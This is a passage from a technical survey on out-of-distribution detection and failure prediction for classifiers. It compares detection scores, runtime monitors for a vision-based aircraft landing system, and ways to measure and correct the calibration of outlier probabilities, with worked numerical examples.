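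| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the training data | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Known broad classes, unseen subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance, an OOD score, did better on two of the three new-class sets and worse everywhere else. For the new-class sets, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the model got wrong, so the last three rows mainly measure OOD detection.

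Rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. At the standard 32-bit precision, many top-class probabilities round to exactly 1, so those predictions can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, computing the softmax at 64-bit precision raised the transformer's failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%.

AURC and failure AUROC still depend only on how a score ranks predictions. An engineer can get a failure probability by fitting Platt scaling to labels that mark each prediction as right or wrong. Jaeger and colleagues did this for scores that fall outside 0 to 1 and found that some of them, including the Mahalanobis distance, had calibration errors competitive with those of softmax. They recommend treating calibration as a separate task from ranking.

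If all the labelled predictions come from ID inputs, Platt scaling estimates only P(failure | ID, s). In the worked example, this estimate would be 15% for a flagged input. The true failure probability is 16% if the OOD inputs are mildly brightened images, but 28% if they belong to new classes.

### Different decisions need different scores

A model can fail because the input is ambiguous or because the model has learned too little. Paplhám and colleagues separate these causes with the regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. Better training could in principle remove the regret, but not the rest of the loss. They derive the best possible score for each task:

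| Task | Best score for an input |
|---|---|
| OOD detection: separate OOD from ID inputs | Likelihood ratio |
| Selective prediction: reject inputs to reduce the loss on the others | Expected loss |
| Regret task: reject inputs to reduce the avoidable loss on the others | Regret |

If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the expected loss is simply the failure probability.

Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images, using the logarithmic loss −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the true label. The first image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier assigns 50% to each. Its expected loss is 0.69, but its regret is 0 because no predictor could do better. The second image is certainly a cat, but the classifier assigns "cat" only 55%. Its expected loss is 0.60, all of it regret. Selective prediction rejects the first image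 before the second, while the regret task rejects the second before the first. An operator who wants to limit both kinds of loss should rank inputs by a weighted sum of the avoidable and unavoidable parts of the expected loss.

The regret is hard to measure because most datasets give one label per image, which doesn't show how ambiguous the image is. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues used it to rank fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by their results on each task. They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones:

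| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret task and selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Regret task and detection of near OOD images | 0.18 |
| Regret task and detection of far OOD images | 0.04 |
| Detection of near and far OOD images | 0.92 |
| Regret task in two training runs | 0.93 |

The last row suggests that random variation between training runs doesn't explain the disagreement with OOD detection. The ranking of methods was almost identical for selective prediction and the regret task, so a method's rank on an OOD benchmark is probably also a poor guide to how well it finds errors.

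The disagreement is smaller in other settings. With two other losses on CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the regret task and OOD detection was between 0.22 and 0.53. On APPA-REAL, a dataset of faces with several age estimates each, the correlation was 0.64 for near OOD images and 0.47 for far ones.

Selective prediction and the regret task can also be weakly correlated. On Treeversity#6, one of several datasets with repeated labels, the correlation was 0.25 when the networks learned from the full spread of human labels. Regret made up only 23% of the networks' expected loss, so most of the loss came from ambiguous images. In such a case, sending the inputs with the highest failure probability to a human reviewer may not help much, because people also disagree about them.

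### Combining an OOD score with a failure score

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use one score for whether an input is OOD and another for confidence in the prediction. Their system accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. Accepted predictions on OOD inputs count as failures, as do wrong predictions on ID inputs.

Adding a nearest-neighbour distance to the maximum softmax probability helped most against far OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, AURC fell from 36.8% to 33.5% when the test set included far OOD images and from 20.2% to 19.7% when it included near ones. With ImageNet, AURC fell from 9.8% to 7.9% for far OOD images and from 24.1% to 22.9% for near ones.

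Part of this gain comes from how the measure is computed. For each share of accepted ID inputs, it uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a threshold can never make the result worse. Li and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then applied them to handwritten digits. Softmax and ReAct together reached an F-measure of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% and 24.9% for each alone. With the best thresholds for the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9%. Combining the scores therefore added 1.1 points over the better single score, while choosing the thresholds on different OOD data lowered the pair's result by 5.9 points.

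### Monitors for aircraft landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested an OOD monitor and an out-of-model-scope monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The OOD monitor flags an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is unusual for the training data. The scope monitor flags a detected runway if the network's internal values lie outside the ranges recorded for correct detections. The table gives some results as shares of all images:

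| Test images | Network fails | OOD monitor: failures flagged | OOD monitor: correct outputs flagged | Scope monitor: failures flagged | Scope monitor: correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Slightly brightened | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

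The network had failed on 21% of the ordinary images that the OOD monitor flagged. That is barely more than its failure rate on all images, so flagging images at random would have worked almost as well. For the scope monitor, the figure was 38%.

Strong noise reversed the comparison. The OOD monitor caught every failure, but only because it flagged every image. The scope monitor flagged 6% of the failures and 46% of the correct outputs, which is worse than flagging at random. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, which the noise also disturbs. The monitor may also have failed because it examines detected runways, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway.

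Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly OOD images first and using the scope monitor on the rest. They also tested a rule that checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the system's intended operating conditions. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the failures on ordinary images, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider losing that many correct outputs unacceptable for safety-critical use.

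*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "out of model scope", but for images for which the network's internal values lack the features it needs for its task. Using about 34 of 512 features, the paper's monitor separated images containing the runway from crops containing none of the runway's corners, with an AUROC of 0.96.

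This test shows that the monitor can recognise a missing runway, but not that it can predict the network's errors when a runway is present. The network's median error in locating runway corners was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because some errors were much larger. Errors of more than two pixels may shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

### Reasons to keep detecting unfamiliar inputs

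The main obstacle to predicting failures is a lack of labels. An engineer can classify images from a new camera as OOD without labelling them, but someone has to label them to find out whether the model failed. Guérin and colleagues call failure detection easy to evaluate because benchmark datasets come with labels, but an engineer rarely has labelled data for conditions the system has not yet encountered.

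New classes cause less difficulty here because the model is wrong about all of them. Changed conditions are harder because the error rate could be 20% or 60%, as in the brightness test. A conformal detector can control its false-alarm rate without examples from the new conditions. Labels can be scarce even for in-distribution inputs. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* notes that methods that learn from a model's training errors may fail when the model is accurate, because it makes few such errors.

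A failure score is also specific to one model. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a different architecture or different weights will probably have a different scope. After retraining, engineers must therefore recheck which test predictions are wrong and recalibrate the failure probability. A monitor that checks only image brightness or the aircraft's position can stay in place. But retraining also changes energy, softmax and other OOD scores that come from the network itself, so monitors that use them don't have this advantage.

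Unfamiliar inputs can matter before any errors appear. Suppose a camera's images slowly darken while the model still gets nearly all of them right. A good failure monitor would raise few alarms, but a growing number of alarms from an OOD detector would give engineers time to repair the camera or label some of the new images. As a similar precaution, the European aviation regulator asks developers to define the operating conditions a machine-learning component is designed for. Outside those conditions, a correct output is weak evidence that the next one will also be correct.

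Some detectors have no model to monitor. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels for anomaly detection, where there may be no underlying prediction task. For example, a cancer registry that searches for implausible records needs to know which records are outliers, and a classifier's error rate would not identify them.

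## How the calibration of a detector is measured

To measure calibration, an evaluator takes many test inputs with known labels and compares the detector's outlier probabilities with the share of inputs that are actually OOD. One input isn't enough to check a probability of 0.7, because that input is either OOD or not.

Evaluators usually plot this comparison as a reliability diagram. They sort the inputs into bins by outlier probability and plot each bin's share of OOD inputs against its average outlier probability. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the detector overstates the chance that those inputs are OOD. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the bin's average probability instead of its centre, because the inputs may cluster at one end of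 the bin.

The calibration error condenses the diagram into one number:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here N is the number of inputs, n_b the number in bin b, p̄_b their average outlier probability and ȳ_b the share of them that are OOD. For example, take 1,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD:

| Average outlier probability | Inputs | OOD inputs | Share OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
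| 0.02 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036. The largest gap, 0.18, is the maximum calibration error.

Both numbers depend on the bins. Suppose a detector gives ten inputs a probability of 0.6 and ten others 0.9, and nine of the first group and six of the second are OOD. With a bin for each group, the error is 0.3. With one bin for all twenty, the average probability and the share of OOD inputs are both 0.75, so the error is 0. Narrow bins can overstate the error, because a bin with few inputs can show a gap by chance. If a perfectly calibrated detector gives 20 inputs a probability of 0.25, the gap between 0.25 and the share that are OOD will still average about 0.08.

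Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, quote a warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results". They use isotonic regression to set the bins instead, and draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecast's curve could deviate from it by chance.

### Which probability a paper has tested

Many OOD papers report a calibration error for the classifier's class probabilities instead of the OOD score. Ray computes it from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are all ID. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) reports calibration and the Brier score for class probabilities, but only AUROC and FPR95 for the OOD score. A low calibration error for class probabilities shows only that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on ID images.

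*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that "expected calibration error" refers to two different calculations. When there are several classes, researchers usually compare the top class probability with accuracy, but when there are only two, they compare the probability of the positive class with the share of positives. Testing an outlier probability requires the two-class calculation, with OOD as the positive class.

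Outlier probabilities are in one respect easier to test than class probabilities, because an outlier probability concerns only one yes-or-no event. Given enough data, a single reliability diagram can show everything about its calibration. With several classes, the top probability can be calibrated even when the others are wrong. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, when their true shares are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Its top probability is calibrated, but the second class is actually the most likely.

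### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p_i and the label y_i, which is 1 for an OOD input and 0 for an ID input:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a detector assigns to an input being OOD and the outcome, which is 1 if the input is OOD and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that if an input's true chance of being OOD is p and the detector assigns it q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when q equals p, and scores with this property are called proper. The average absolute difference is not proper, because a detector minimises its expected absolute error on an input with a 30% chance of being OOD by assigning it a probability of 0.

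Besides calibration, the Brier score depends on how well the probabilities separate the two groups. Grouping the inputs by stated probability splits it into two parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − ȳ_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k)

The first sum is the calibration term, and the second is the refinement term, which is 0 if every group consists entirely of outliers or entirely of inliers. If outliers make up 10% of the inputs, the detector from the first section that gives outliers 0.51 and inliers 0.49 has a Brier score of 0.24, all from the calibration term. The other detector from that section, which gives every input 0.1, has a score of 0.09, all from the refinement term. The constant detector gets the better (lower) score even though its output doesn't distinguish outliers from inliers, while converting 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0 would make the other detector perfect.

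Dimitriadis and colleagues write the same score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always states the base rate, and discrimination is how much a recalibrated forecast improves on it. They applied this to forecasts of solar flares, for which the uncertainty was 0.211:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
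| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| SIDC | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| ASSA | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

ASSA has a better Brier score than MCSTAT because it is better calibrated, but MCSTAT separates days with and without flares better. Removing the miscalibration would lower MCSTAT's score to 0.159 and ASSA's only to 0.177. MCSTAT is therefore the better choice for a user who can recalibrate the forecasts.

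The logarithmic score is another proper score, but it becomes infinite if a single outlier gets a probability of 0. This makes it a poor choice for evaluating label-free conversions such as Gaussian scaling, which gives 0 to every input that scores at or below the mean.

### Why rare outliers defeat the averages

Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are outliers. The table compares three detectors. The first gives every input an outlier probability of 0, and the second gives every input the base rate of 0.01. The third flags nine outliers and 50 inliers. It gives each flagged input a probability of 0.153, which is the fraction of flagged inputs that are outliers, and gives every other input 0.001.

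| Detector | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score on outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every input | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 for every input | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 0.153 if flagged, otherwise 0.001 | 0 | 0.0086 | 0.75 |

The all-zero detector assigns every input an outlier probability of 0%, so its average error on outliers is 1, the maximum. Its calibration error is only 0.01, because 1% of the inputs are outliers. A reader who sees only the calibration error could easily mistake the detector for a good one.

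The Brier score barely distinguishes the detector that flags inputs from the all-zero detector, since finding nine of the ten outliers improves it by only 0.0014. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) gives the same warning about a model that never predicts a disease that is present in one of 100 images. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes that the Brier score can favour naive systems when events are rare, and describes the Brier skill score, which compares a system with a naive one. The skill score, measured as the percentage improvement over always stating the base rate, is 13% for the detector that flags inputs and −1% for the all-zero detector.

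### Measuring sharpness, refinement and calibration separately

Röchner and colleagues, in *Evaluating outlier probabilities*, ask for three properties and measure each with its own error:

| Property | Ideal outlier probabilities | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | All are 0 or 1 | Average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) over the inputs |
| Refinement | Inputs with similar probabilities are all outliers or all inliers | Average of 4ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) over the bins, weighted by size |
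| Calibration | Each equals the chance that an input with that score is an outlier | The calibration error defined above |

Sharpness doesn't depend on the labels, so a detector that assigns 0 and 1 at random is perfectly sharp. A detector that gives every outlier 0 and every inlier 1 is both sharp and refined, but its calibration is as bad as possible. If probabilities are both sharp and calibrated, every input given 1 is an outlier and every input given 0 is an inlier, so the probabilities are also refined.

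To test the measures, Röchner and colleagues created 125 artificial sets of outlier probabilities, each with 900 inliers and 100 outliers. They varied how much the two groups overlapped and deliberately miscalibrated some sets. The calibration error hardly changed with the overlap, and the refinement error hardly changed with the calibration, while the Brier score changed with both. They got similar results when they altered the probabilities from 231 real sets of scores. They recommend reporting the Brier score together with the three separate errors.

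They also propose equal-area bins, because outlier probabilities are usually crowded near 0. If all bins have the same width, those near 1 contain few inputs, while putting the same number of inputs in each bin makes the top bin very wide. In equal-area bins, the width of a bin times its number of inputs is constant. For example, a bin of width 0.02 with 200 inputs has the same area as one of width 0.2 with 20 inputs.

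When the scores on the 231 real datasets were scaled linearly to the interval from 0 to 1 and split into ten bins of equal width, the lowest bin held about 40% of the inputs on average. When the bins instead held equal numbers of inputs, the highest bin covered nearly 60% of the interval. With equal-area bins, the lowest bin held less than 20% of the inputs and the highest covered less than 35% of the interval. The results still depend on the number of bins, so Röchner and colleagues average the results for 5 to 20 bins.

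### What stratified measures say about calibration

Inliers can dominate all these averages, so Röchner and colleagues also compute each measure separately for outliers and inliers. They call these versions stratified. A weighted measure then combines the two:

weighted measure = λ × (measure for outliers) + (1 − λ) × (measure for inliers)

In their experiments, changing only the outliers' probabilities hardly affected the ordinary measures but did affect the stratified measures for outliers. The all-zero detector has a Brier score of 1 on outliers and 0 on inliers, so its weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 0.5. Its ordinary score is only 0.01, which hides its failure on outliers.

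The Brier score on outliers alone doesn't measure calibration, because a detector that gives every input an outlier probability of 1 gets a perfect score. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) criticises the measure because methods that overestimated the probability of the rare class scored better on it than a method whose reliability plots were mostly close to the diagonal. Conversely, Prati and Johari point out that a constant forecast equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has errors on both classes.

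Combining the groups doesn't restore the original meaning. The ordinary Brier score is already a weighted sum:

Brier score = π × (score on outliers) + (1 − π) × (score on inliers)

Here π is the base rate in the test set. Replacing π with λ gives the Brier score for a test set in which a share λ of the inputs are outliers, so the expected weighted score is best for probabilities that are correct for that mix. At a base rate of 1%, an input flagged by the detector in the first section has a 15.4% chance of being OOD. With λ = 0.5, however, the detector gets the best expected score by giving that input a probability of 94.7%, which is correct for a base rate of 50%. With the same λ, a detector that gives every input a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, which is better than the 0.49 scored by one that gives every input the true base rate of 0.01.

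The choice between the ordinary and balanced scores can change which model ranks higher. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) compares two models fitted to simulated data in which 13% of the examples belong to the rare class. One of the models gives that class more weight. The unweighted model has the better ordinary Brier score (0.09 against 0.18), but the weighted model has the better balanced score (0.17 against 0.28). The paper recommends the balanced score for imbalanced data. That makes sense if both classes matter equally, but not if users will read the outputs as probabilities for data with the original class proportions.

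The stratified calibration error has a different meaning. For outliers, it weights each bin by its number of outliers, but still compares the average probability with the share of outliers in the original mix:

calibration error for outliers = Σ (o_b / O) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here o_b is the number of outliers in bin b and O is the total number of outliers. Suppose a detector gives 20 of 1,000 inputs an outlier probability of 0.9 and the other 980 a probability of 0.005, and each group contains five outliers. The ordinary calibration error is only 0.013, because the overconfident bin holds just 2% of the inputs. But that bin holds half the outliers, so the calibration error for outliers is 0.325. This error matters to an operator who acts on high probabilities.

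However, the calibration error for outliers doesn't show that the all-zero detector is useless. All the inputs are in one bin with a gap of 0.01, so the error is 0.01 no matter how the evaluator weights the bin. By this error alone, the all-zero detector looks far better than the overconfident one, even though the overconfident one concentrates half of the outliers among 20 inputs.

### From probabilities to labels

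Röchner and colleagues also tested whether better outlier probabilities lead to better labels. They converted each of the 231 real sets of scores to probabilities in four ways and labelled every input with a probability above 0.5 as an outlier. For each set, they compared the ranking of the four conversions by probability quality with their ranking by label quality.

When λ was small, conversions with better weighted Brier scores tended to have higher precision and F-measure but lower detection rates, and the opposite was true when λ was large. This fits the interpretation of λ as a base rate, because a larger λ rewards higher probabilities, and more inputs are labeled as outliers when probabilities are higher. Choosing the conversion with the best weighted Brier score improved the F-measure only for λ below about 0.2.

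For every λ, conversions with a lower calibration error had higher precision and F-measure but a lower detection rate. Röchner and colleagues infer that these conversions labelled many inputs, including many outliers, as inliers. The all-zero detector labels every input as an inlier. Linear scaling often gives most inputs low probabilities, which may also explain why it reduced the calibration error for outliers the most in their other study.

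If most outliers have scores at which an input has less than a 50% chance of being an outlier, a calibrated detector should assign those outliers probabilities below 0.5. These results therefore don't mean that calibration harms decisions. An operator who considers a missed outlier worse than a false alarm should lower the threshold instead of choosing a conversion that overstates the probabilities. The evidence is also limited, because each comparison ranked only four conversions.

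### A detector that ranks perfectly but is poorly calibrated

The autoencoder in *phepy* reached an AUROC of 1 on simulated measurements of aerosols (small particles in the air), but its confidence that ID inputs were ID was clearly too low.

The paper's definition of confidence may explain part of the problem. For its simpler examples, *phepy* converts a detector's score into a percentage based on its rank among the scores of validation data. If the aerosol test used the same conversion, confidence would behave much like a conformal p-value, with ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the detector also separated the two groups perfectly, the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 would contain only ID inputs, but their average confidence would be about 0.25. A rank among ID scores is not the probability of being ID, so even a perfect detector would look underconfident in this diagram.

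Retraining with weighted artificial OOD inputs brought the curve close to the diagonal. The weighting reduces the influence of artificial inputs that resemble real ID data:

weight = 1 − f_ID / max(f_ID, f_OOD)

Here f_ID and f_OOD are the probability densities of the ID and artificial OOD inputs. An artificial input gets a weight of 0 where ID inputs are at least as dense as artificial ones, and 0.5 where artificial inputs are twice as dense. With equal numbers of both, ideal training would then give an input where the weight is 0.5 a 50% chance of being ID, although Bayes' rule gives 33%.

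The weighting can therefore distort the probabilities where the groups overlap, but the test could hardly detect this because its ID and artificial data were easy to separate. After retraining, most inputs had a confidence near 0 or 1, and a detector can be almost perfectly calibrated on such inputs just by classifying them correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a confidence of 0.5 would be accurate on harder inputs.

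### What a benchmark can show

A reliability diagram shows calibration for the mix of ID and OOD inputs in the test set. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, and the detector gives an outlier probability of 0.5 to 100 of each. That probability is calibrated, because half of the inputs that receive it are OOD. If there are 1,000 ID inputs but only ten OOD inputs of the same kind as before, about 100 ID inputs and one OOD input will get 0.5, so the correct probability is about 1%.

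Prati and Johari prove the general result that a detector perfectly calibrated at one base rate is miscalibrated at every other if at least one stated probability occurs among both ID and OOD inputs. Probabilities can be corrected for a new base rate under certain conditions, but the corrected probabilities differ from the ones the benchmark tested. Changing the kind of OOD input can also change the share of OOD inputs in each bin, even if the base rate stays the same. A paper that reports calibration should therefore state how many ID and OOD inputs it used and where they came from.

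Conformal p-values need a different check because they don't estimate the share of OOD inputs. The evaluator computes p-values for fresh ID inputs and checks whether they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 5% should be at most 0.05, about 10% at most 0.1, and so on. The probability that an ID input gets a p-value of at most t has the upper limit of t described earlier. For continuous scores, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower limit of ⌊t(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out scores and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

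These limits hold on average over calibration sets, as Bates and colleagues stress, so the p-values from one calibration set needn't be exactly uniform. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the actual false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets. Testing on 10,000 fresh ID inputs adds a sampling error of only about 0.2 points. A standard uniformity test that allows only for this sampling error would often reject a valid method. The evaluator can avoid this by allowing for both sources of variation or by repeating the check with several calibration sets.

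An engineer can run this check without OOD inputs, but needs them to measure the detection rate.

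## Whether an input has one probability of being out-of-distribution

A reliability diagram shows how well outlier probabilities are calibrated on one test set. They may not be calibrated in a user's deployment, because the correct probability for an input depends on what the OOD inputs there look like and how common they are.

Suppose each input is a single number. ID inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a detector receives an input of 3. Bayes' rule gives a different answer for each of three possible OOD distributions:

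| OOD inputs follow | Likelihood ratio at 3 | Chance of being OOD, base rate 1% | Chance of being OOD, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 54.6 | 36% | 86% |
| N(0, 9) | 18.2 | 16% | 67% |
| N(−4, 1) | 0.000000002 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In all three rows, about one ID input in 740 scores 3 or higher, so a conformal p-value would be about 0.001, and no amount of ID data can show which row is right. In the last row, OOD inputs cluster around −4 and almost never reach 3, so an input that scores 3 is almost certainly a rare ID input.

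An engineer who considers the three distributions equally plausible can average their likelihood ratios to get 24.3, which gives a probability of 20% at a base rate of 1%. The 20% is a reasonable estimate, but it depends on weights the engineer chose, and it is wrong under each of the three distributions.

Even in a single deployment, two calibrated detectors can give the same input different probabilities if they use different information about it. Suppose OOD inputs follow N(4, 1) and the score is the distance from 0, so that 3 and −3 get the same score. Among inputs with a score of 3, 22% are OOD, so a detector that gives them all a probability of 0.22 is calibrated. A detector that also uses the sign can give the input at 3 a probability of 0.36 and be calibrated too.

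A detector that gives every input the base rate is calibrated in all three rows. Suppose a detector gives some inputs 0.005 and the rest 0.3, and both groups include ID inputs. If OOD inputs move from one group to the other, the share of OOD inputs changes in both groups, but the stated probabilities stay the same. At most one way of dividing the OOD inputs between the groups makes both probabilities correct. An informative outlier probability therefore depends on an assumption about the OOD inputs.

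### Correcting for a different base rate

The base rate is the easier part to correct. If the ID and OOD inputs are each distributed as before and only their proportions change, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Take an outlier probability of 0.9 that is calibrated on a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. The odds are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1% they become 9 to 99, and the probability falls to 0.083. The same calculation for other values gives:

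| Probability on a half-and-half benchmark | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Correcting for the base rate magnifies small errors near 1. Outlier probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same on the benchmark, but at a base rate of 1% they become 50% and 91%. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to count the few ID inputs that get such high values. Among 1,000 benchmark inputs with these values, about ten would be ID if the true probability were 0.99, and about one if it were 0.999.

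The base rate can also differ between inputs in the same deployment. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, derives the same correction for studies that test thousands of genes for a difference between patients and healthy people. Suppose 90% of all genes show no real difference, and one gene's test result implies a 40% chance that it is one of them. If earlier research had put this gene's chance of a real difference at 50%, the 40% would fall to 6.9%. Similarly, if one of a company's ten cameras is failing, the same score should give a higher outlier probability for that camera than for the others.

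The base-rate correction doesn't account for a change in the kind of OOD input. In the first example, a benchmark in which half the inputs are OOD, drawn from N(4, 1), gives the input at 3 a 98% probability of being OOD. Correcting for a base rate of 1% lowers this to 36%. If the OOD inputs in deployment follow N(0, 9) instead, the correct probability at the same base rate is 16%.

### What a detector learns from sample outliers

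Many detectors train on a collection of sample outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that if a classifier learns to separate ID inputs from these outliers with the usual logarithmic loss, its ideal output is the probability that an input is OOD. That probability depends on which outliers are in the training data and what share of the data they make up. An engineer can correct for the share afterwards, but the output still depends on the choice of outliers.

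For example, a detector trained on equal numbers of ID inputs from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(4, 1) should learn that high inputs are OOD. It then gives an input at −4 an outlier probability of about 4 in 100 billion, although almost no ID inputs are that low. If the OOD inputs in deployment follow N(−4, 1), the detector will accept nearly all of them with high confidence.

Broader training outliers reduce this risk. With training outliers drawn from N(0, 9), the input at −4 gets an OOD probability of 99.8%. But if the real OOD inputs follow N(4, 1) and have a base rate of 1%, the output for the input at 3, corrected for that base rate, is 16% when it should be 36%. Bitterwolf and colleagues also note that the probability is undefined for inputs that neither training group could contain, so they consider it sensible to choose training outliers that cover the whole input space. The probability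 is then defined for every input, but it can still be wrong for the mix of inputs seen in deployment.

Some training methods mix in another quantity. Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a classifier to give all K classes equal probability on the sample outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the top-class probability that ideal training would produce:

P(ID | x) × [max P(class | x, ID) − 1/K] + 1/K

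This number depends on both the outlier probability and how ambiguous the classes are, as does the top-class probability of a classifier with an extra class for out-of-distribution inputs. Recovering the outlier probability from this number would require a separate estimate of that ambiguity.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how well training on sample outliers generalises to other outliers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the OOD class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Two classes of outliers are very few, and a larger collection would cover more cases, but the experiment illustrates how an unfamiliar input's outlier probability depends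 on which training examples it resembles.

### Scores from a classifier answer other questions

Detectors that use an ordinary classifier have no sample outliers to learn from. Softmax and energy scores reflect how sure the classifier is about the label, while the Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's representation of the input is from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

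The two can differ greatly when training doesn't require a classifier to learn the features that distinguish OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs were almost the same as those for cats, because its training never required it to separate them. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

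Label uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is OOD, because classifiers can be uncertain about ID inputs and confident about OOD ones. Some pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show several objects and could carry several labels. Classifiers were unusually uncertain about these pictures, although they are ID. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.6 for distinguishing them from photographs of new classes. A language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another was confident on sentence pairs from two other datasets. A threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs also accepted more than 90% of these OOD pairs.

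Another problem with feature distances is that the most useful features depend on the OOD data. Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the directions in their internal descriptions that best separated ID images from a given OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that worked best against photographs of new classes made the distance worse at detecting textures and pictures of plants and animals. An engineer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive therefore can't obtain the ten-point gain. Converting a score to a probability is difficult for the same reason, because a distance that is strong evidence of one kind of OOD input may be weak evidence of another.

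Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, and treated its remaining error as the part that no feature-based detector could remove. Even for a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, this error was over 5% for photographs of new classes. A non-linear classifier might reduce it further by finding differences that a linear one misses. The linear classifier, which had seen OOD data, did far better than the existing detectors, so much of the difficulty lies in not knowing the OOD data.

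Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That is a better question to ask than whether the label is uncertain, but it has no single answer until someone specifies the other distribution. They also say that examples for an OOD class must represent the inputs the detector will receive, and that this is often unrealistic.

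### What ID data alone cannot settle

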